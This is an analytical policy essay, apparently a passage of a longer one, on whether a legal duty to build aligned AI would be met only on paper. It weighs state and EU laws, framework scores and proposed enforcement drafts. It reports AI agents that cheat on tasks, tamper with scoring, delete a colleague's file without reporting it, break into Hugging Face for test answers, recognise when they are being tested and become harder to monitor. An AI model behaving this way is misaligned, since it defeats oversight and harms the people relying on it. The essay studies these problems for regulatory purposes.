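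The largest frontier developers can't plausibly claim that the state laws don't cover them, but the definitions leave them some room. SB 53 counts the computing used to train a model and to modify an earlier one. If a developer trains a model on the outputs of a separate, larger model, the law doesn't mention the larger model's computing, so a capable model trained this way might fall below the threshold. The transparency report is due only when a developer "deploys" a model, which doesn't include giving it to others mainly for development or evaluation. A developer could try to describe an early public release as an evaluation. To address part of the problem, California asks its Department of Technology to reassess the definitions every year and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

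The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and relies on a joint committee of two private European organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to translate them into technical standards. This leaves much of the discretion to private standards bodies. Kaminski and Selbst describe the Act as a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and softer technical standards within, and warn that this arrangement threatens both the substance of the law and its legitimacy. A standards committee can easily specify how to document a risk assessment, but deciding how much risk to people's rights is tolerable is a political choice.

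The EU has postponed most of these rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate. Kaminski and Selbst add that the Act gives individuals no right of redress, whereas the GDPR lets people challenge a regulator's decision in court. Anyone can report a suspected violation to the AI Office, but reporting it doesn't let them force the office to act.

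### Scoring the frameworks

In September 2026 a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in a letter to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into whether AI companies were following their own safety commitments (ARI, 2026). Researchers have learned a little about this by comparing companies' frameworks with good practice elsewhere and their promises with public evidence.

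Lily Stelling and colleagues took the first approach in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the top scorer could have gained 17 percentage points by adopting what its competitors already did. Almost no company set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or specified a capability level at which it would pause development.

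These scores measure what companies wrote, so a developer could raise its score by rewording its framework without changing its practices, and a careful developer with a short framework would score badly. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria, since nuclear and aviation companies can estimate failure rates from long experience that AI developers lack. The lack of numerical risk limits is still a serious gap, because it is hard for a developer to break a commitment that never states how much risk is too much.

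In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against eight commitments that companies had made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But a company that protects its weights well and keeps the details secret would also score zero. The study is therefore better evidence about openness than about security, the area where outsiders have the least information.

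### A late report, an ambiguous promise and a changed release

In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish a report with every significant new public model, but it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without one. It published a six-page model card about three weeks later. Google had labelled the release experimental and maintained that it was keeping its commitments. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the safety pledge it had made at a summit in Seoul. Nobody has linked the delay to any harm, but people were using the model while outsiders had no report to examine. SB 53 would now require Google to publish the report by the day of the release, unless it could show that the release was mainly for evaluation.

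A dispute in February 2026 shows how a company can keep control of a framework that legally binds it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose cybersecurity capability OpenAI had rated as high. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and said the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that it didn't believe this one could. OpenAI had thus written the rule, interpreted it and assessed whether it applied to the model. A regulator could challenge each step, but it would need its own evidence of what the model can do.

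Frameworks have also changed what developers do. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule this out. It had not established that the model had this ability, but it applied the stricter protections that its framework reserved for models that did. It added filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and tightened the security around the model's weights. The framework did not prevent the release. Outsiders could test the filters by asking the model forbidden questions, but they had to rely on Anthropic's word about the new security measures.

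## Would a duty to build aligned AI be met only on paper?

An alignment duty would go further than any of these laws. It would require a model's goals and conduct to match human intentions, and nobody could check most of this.

Examiners can check a model's conduct in scenarios they choose, by giving it a task with an opportunity to cheat and counting how often it cheats over many runs. They can't check its conduct in every later condition, because those conditions will include users, tools and opportunities for misconduct that nobody has anticipated. The model's goals are even harder to check, because a model that shares its developer's aims and one that behaves well because it expects a test can produce the same record.

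Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which a model really could go rogue and succeed. Examiners can't safely test a model in these situations, since a model that failed would already be out of control. They have to use imitations and hope the model can't tell the difference.

Even a clean record in chosen scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would complete 1,000 test runs without a failure about one time in 20, so an examiner who sees that result can't confidently rule out such a rate. At a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use.

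The drafters would also have to decide whose intentions an aligned AI should follow. For example, a user might want help hiding income that lawmakers intended to tax.

### What current tests measure

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on this measure and averages their results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

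Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

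A spread from 0.8 to 62.8% is useful to a regulator because it shows that a test can distinguish between models that their developers would all call trustworthy. Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8%, so a developer's reputation is a poor guide to any particular model.

But measured cheating rates depend on who measures them and how. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that all five models in a set of British government security tests had taken banned shortcuts. When the models were asked about this afterwards, their answers called it wrong less than half the time. These results are compatible with Gray Swan's low figures, because the tasks were different and a model counts as having cheated even if it did so in only one run in a hundred. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which ran the tests, used an AI monitor to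 review the runs and treats its counts as lower bounds. NIST gives a similar warning about its own review of cheating by agents. A statute that set a maximum cheating rate would therefore have to specify how cheating is detected as well as which test is used.

An AI model's conduct can also change sharply with the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. A model could therefore pass a test of single agents and still behave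 badly in the teams that customers use.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about large ones. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August that gives this some support, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. It is much less safe to infer that a model that rarely cheats on office chores will behave well on larger tasks, because it may never have had a strong incentive to cheat.

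### Training for the test, and training that carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started with a model that misbehaved in 22% of runs on three fictional tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, in which the assistant resisted the temptation, reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%.

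Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model that Anthropic had trained partly this way, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

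Another method carried over better to new situations. The researchers trained the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas. These conversations were quite unlike the tests, in which the model itself had to act. The training matched the earlier improvement on the tests with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

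Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents devised training methods for ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, by improving scores on several public tests at once. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

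These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers had already defined and could measure, and a fix for a known kind of deception may well work on new examples of it. That doesn't show it would work on kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described. A duty limited to named failures would therefore be much easier to enforce than a duty to be aligned.

A model's goals pose a separate difficulty. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same final training in good conduct. The models ended up with different values, and an inspector who reviewed only the final training could not have told which values each model had drawn from it.

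Models may also detect when they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that translates a model's internal state into readable text. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which its internal state reflected a belief that it was being tested, but its written answers did not reveal this.

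### Where the predictors point

The conditions that made formal compliance real in other fields give mixed signals here.

Some AI failures become visible quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a security test. By August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) had reported that the agents had communicated and collaborated beforehand, and that members of Congress were demanding action. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, describes unauthorized online actions during a British evaluation that summer. Users notice smaller failures, and Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 of their reports. An AI classifier rated 121 as severe, though nobody has verified them. A model that subtly slanted its advice would be much harder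 to notice, because each bad answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

Examiners' greatest advantage over earlier cases is that they can inspect an AI model repeatedly. A court can't ask an employer to make the same promotion decision 1,000 times with only the candidate's race changed, but an examiner with access to a model can run almost exactly that test, as often as the budget allows. The advantage shrinks if the model can detect when it is being tested, or if the developer uses a more capable version internally than the one it submits.

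There is little evidence about whether safety officers have real authority. California and New York let developers choose their own internal governance, and outsiders rarely learn whether anyone could have stopped a release.

A legal duty to build aligned models would probably discourage developers from being candid about misalignment. Anthropic published its own models' failures when no law made misalignment an offence. Under such a duty, the same publication would be close to admitting an offence, and a cautious lawyer might advise against running the experiments at all. Sarbanes-Oxley created a similar problem.

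The assessors' independence is doubtful too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces funders and staff shared by AI companies and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that wants outside evaluators embedded in developers, like resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Transluce, an evaluator, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that OpenAI employees gave 6% of its 2025 revenue and Anthropic employees 32%, all as unconditional donations. It had done no paid evaluations, and it refuses money that comes with editorial control. Such ties create a motive for leniency, but Bak-Coleman's evidence doesn't show that any evaluation result was false.

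Outside evaluators' access matters as well as money. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to admitting them will produce meaningful oversight. Financial firms face a related problem in climate reporting, where there is no accepted method and asset managers choose who supplies their risk estimates. Mercure and Abrams (2026), in *The Profitable Market for Climate Risk-Washing*, argue that this pulls honest suppliers towards flattering results.

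Many people who work on alignment at these companies want it to succeed, and some publish their doubts. Their commitment helps only if it affects training and release decisions.

Developers also have commercial reasons to want obedient models, since a customer who loses a 9,100-megabyte file will complain. But these reasons don't cover every kind of misalignment. Customers may enjoy flattery, which Gray Swan found in 17.0% of its tests of Gemini 4 Hydrogen. They also have little reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

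| Predictor | Direction for an alignment duty | Strength | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure becomes visible later | Substantive for conspicuous failures, symbolic for subtle ones | Weak | Serious incidents that stay hidden for years, or reliable ways to detect subtle ones |
| Inspectors examine operations | Substantive, if the law guarantees access | Strong | Models that recognize tests and behave differently in use |
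| The responsible officer has authority | Unclear | Very weak | Records of officers stopping releases, or of executives overruling them, would settle the direction |
| Candour costs the firm little | Symbolic, because candour would be costly | Moderate | Lower penalties for developers that report and repair a failure |
| Someone other than the firm chooses and pays the assessor | Symbolic under present arrangements | Moderate | A public body that assigns assessors and pays them |
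| Staff are committed to the goal | Substantive | Weak | Releases that go ahead over the staff's objections |
| Compliance serves the firm's commercial interest | Substantive for everyday reliability | Moderate | Customers who prefer models that flatter them or cut corners |

### Few firms, and a question they can't answer

There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could get to know them all, which was impossible with thousands of cocoa farms. But the small number means that nobody can compare 500 developers under one rule with 500 under another, although an examiner can compare thousands of runs of different models. The same few companies also employ many of the people who understand the subject, so regulators will tend to learn from them what counts as good practice.

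A greater difference is that a developer may not know whether it has complied. Management-based regulation relies on firms knowing their own hazards, but an AI developer only partly knows what its model has learned. Anthropic called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" in August 2026. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose a catastrophic action. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considered most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones.

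This contradicts the earlier sanction model, which assumed that a firm could achieve substantive compliance by spending a known amount. A developer might spend the money and still release a misaligned model, and a fine would then punish bad luck as much as neglect. Executives who had to certify that a model was aligned would also have a reason not to look very hard for problems, as they do under Sarbanes-Oxley.

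### The case that the duty would become symbolic

A pessimist could argue as follows:

1. Nobody can establish that a model is aligned in all the conditions it will meet, so enforcers have to judge its developer by a substitute, such as a plan, a certificate or a score.
2. The substitute is cheaper to produce than alignment.
3. Enforcers can't tell a developer that did the real work from one that produced only the substitute, so penalties don't make the real work worthwhile.
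4. Because few companies understand the subject, their habits become the accepted meaning of compliance.
5. Once that has happened, regulators and courts stop asking whether the habits work.

Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, expects something similar in Europe. She argues that regulators will default to technical compliance measures because the Act treats systemic risk as a technical property of models. She also claims that the Act doesn't engage with alignment. This is slightly too strong, since Recital 110 mentions alignment, though no binding article defines it.

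A substitute for direct measurement is hard to avoid, at least for a model's goals, but some substitutes are better than others. A written plan describes what a developer intends to do, whereas a test on unfamiliar tasks directly samples how the model behaves.

A developer won't always save money by training an AI only to score well on a test. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, the training that carried over to situations outside the test needed far less data than the training that imitated the test. But someone had to discover that method first, and the next failure may not have a remedy that needs so little data.

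Whether enforcers can tell the difference depends on what they look at. Both models in that experiment would have looked good on the familiar test, but the separate audit distinguished them. The pessimist is right about documents and published tests, but much less so about tests the developer hasn't seen.

The prediction that company habits will define compliance has partly come true, since California and New York built their laws on frameworks that developers had invented. It is too early to know whether regulators will come to defer to companies. The EU's AI Office found the first documents on the summer's incidents insufficient, which is a good sign, but deference in American courts grew over decades, so this early scrutiny may not last.

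The pessimistic argument therefore holds for goals and rare conditions, but not for everyday conduct that examiners can sample. The most likely abuse is that a developer does well on the tests and presents the score as proof that it has met the whole duty.

### The case that it would build expertise

An optimist would expect that the duty would change who works at AI companies and what those companies can measure. Every developer would have to employ people who study alignment, even those that now do little alignment work. These employees might gradually turn ceremonial compliance into real practice, as the budget specialists did in the government agency that Tilcsik studied. Regulators, insurers and customers would need to judge compliance, so they would pay for better tests. Legislators could tighten the duty as the tests improved.

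A duty would probably change staffing most at the companies that do worst now. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in Gray Swan's cheating test, according to Faisal, and both companies already have large alignment teams. A rival might hire such a team only because it had to and still get some benefit from it, as employers did from diversity committees, or it might equally buy a ready-made evaluation report instead.

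Better measures have also been appearing without a legal duty. Gray Swan's tracker, the automated researchers, and the tool that reads a model's internal state all appeared in 2026. That tool helped AI investigators work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without seeing the data that had made it misaligned. This weakens the claim that measurement depends on legal pressure. But outsiders need a model's internal data to use such a tool, and only the developer has that data for closed models. Guaranteed access for outsiders may be the most valuable thing a statute could add.

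Some existing measures are getting worse. Examiners often rely on the reasoning a model writes as it works. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

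The essay *Returning to ARC* describes better detection of misalignment as a possible foundation for regulation. It also reports that even people who are optimistic about monitoring and control expect those methods to fail eventually, at a point when humans could not recognize malicious behaviour even if someone pointed it out. Legislators therefore can't assume that tests will improve every year. A duty would build expertise only if the law let examiners replace a measure that had stopped working and also funded the research to find another.

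The optimistic argument is weaker as a prediction, because several things must go right for it to hold, while the pessimistic one mostly depends on people behaving as they have before. But nearly every step in the optimistic argument depends on something legislators can write into the law.

### One duty, three drafts

A legislature that wants developers to ensure that their models don't cheat, deceive or evade control might consider three drafts of a law. The first requires an alignment plan, a responsible officer and an annual certificate. The second limits misbehaviour to 2% on a published test. The third has a public body assign examiners and pay them from a levy on developers. The examiners run 200 new scenarios in each examination and fail any model that misbehaves in more than 20. This draft also sets a much smaller penalty for a developer that promptly reports and repairs a failure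 it finds itself.

A developer has a model that misbehaves in 20% of runs. Its options, with invented figures, are:

| What the developer does | Total cost | Misbehaviour on the published test | Misbehaviour on new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the documents | 1 million | 20% | 20% |
| Writes them and trains on cases like the test | 5 million | 1% | 18% |
| Writes them and trains broadly | 15 million | 3% | 5% |

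Under the document requirement, the cheapest way to comply costs 1 million and leaves the model as it was. The plan can still be honest. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of matching outside participants in its bug bounty at finding ways around certain safeguards. It said it would judge success through its own report, and it marked the goal complete in October. The work was specific and included a real comparison, although it concerned misuse and not alignment. But the company chose the goal, assessed the result and declared success. A less careful developer could follow the same steps with an easier goal, and its certificate would look just as good.

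Under the draft that sets a fixed test score, the developer spends 5 million and passes with a model that misbehaves in 1% of test cases but 18% of new situations. Broad training would have produced a much safer model, but that model would have failed the test by a percentage point. Making broad training cheaper wouldn't solve this, because the developer would still have to add test-like cases to get under the limit. The test would also stop being informative once every developer trained for it. This draft has one advantage over requiring documents, since it catches a developer that does nothing.

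Under the outside examination, training on cases like last year's test no longer helps much. In 200 new scenarios, the narrowly trained model would misbehave about 36 times and the broadly trained one about 10 times, so examiners would almost always fail the first and pass the second. If failing costs more than the extra 10 million, the developer pays for broad training. Changing the tests would normally make a rule harder to enforce, as in Wijen's trade-off, but here examiners can observe the conduct directly.

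Suppose the developer's staff discover that the model hides mistakes during long unsupervised tasks. Under the document requirement, they might add a paragraph to the plan. Under the fixed score, the discovery doesn't affect the result, and reporting it can only cause the developer trouble. Under the third draft, reporting it reduces the penalty, and examiners can improve the next round of tests by adding long unsupervised tasks for every developer. The reduction has to depend on fixing the problem. Otherwise, developers could report the same failure year after year, as some companies did with weak financial controls.

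The third draft has weaknesses its drafters would need to address. A developer may object that it can't prepare for secret scenarios. Examiners could respond by publishing the kinds of conduct they test and how they score it, while keeping the scenarios themselves private. Examiners would also need access to the model's internals to look for signs that it recognizes a test. And a test of 200 runs has only about a 1 in 500 chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, so incident reports and whistleblowers would still matter.

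Examiners may also have reasons to be lenient. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the employment check in AEF-1, the Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also finds that the standard can't stop evaluators from worrying about future access. Central assignment would remove that worry, since examiners would no longer need an invitation. But developers could still offer examiners better-paid jobs, so the law would need a waiting period before examiners could accept them.

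No version of the duty would let anyone verify a model's goals. If the statute still required those goals to match human intentions, developers could meet that requirement only by producing a document. A better draft would limit the enforceable duty to how a model behaves on unseen tests, and require developers to investigate and report any evidence that a model is pursuing unintended goals.
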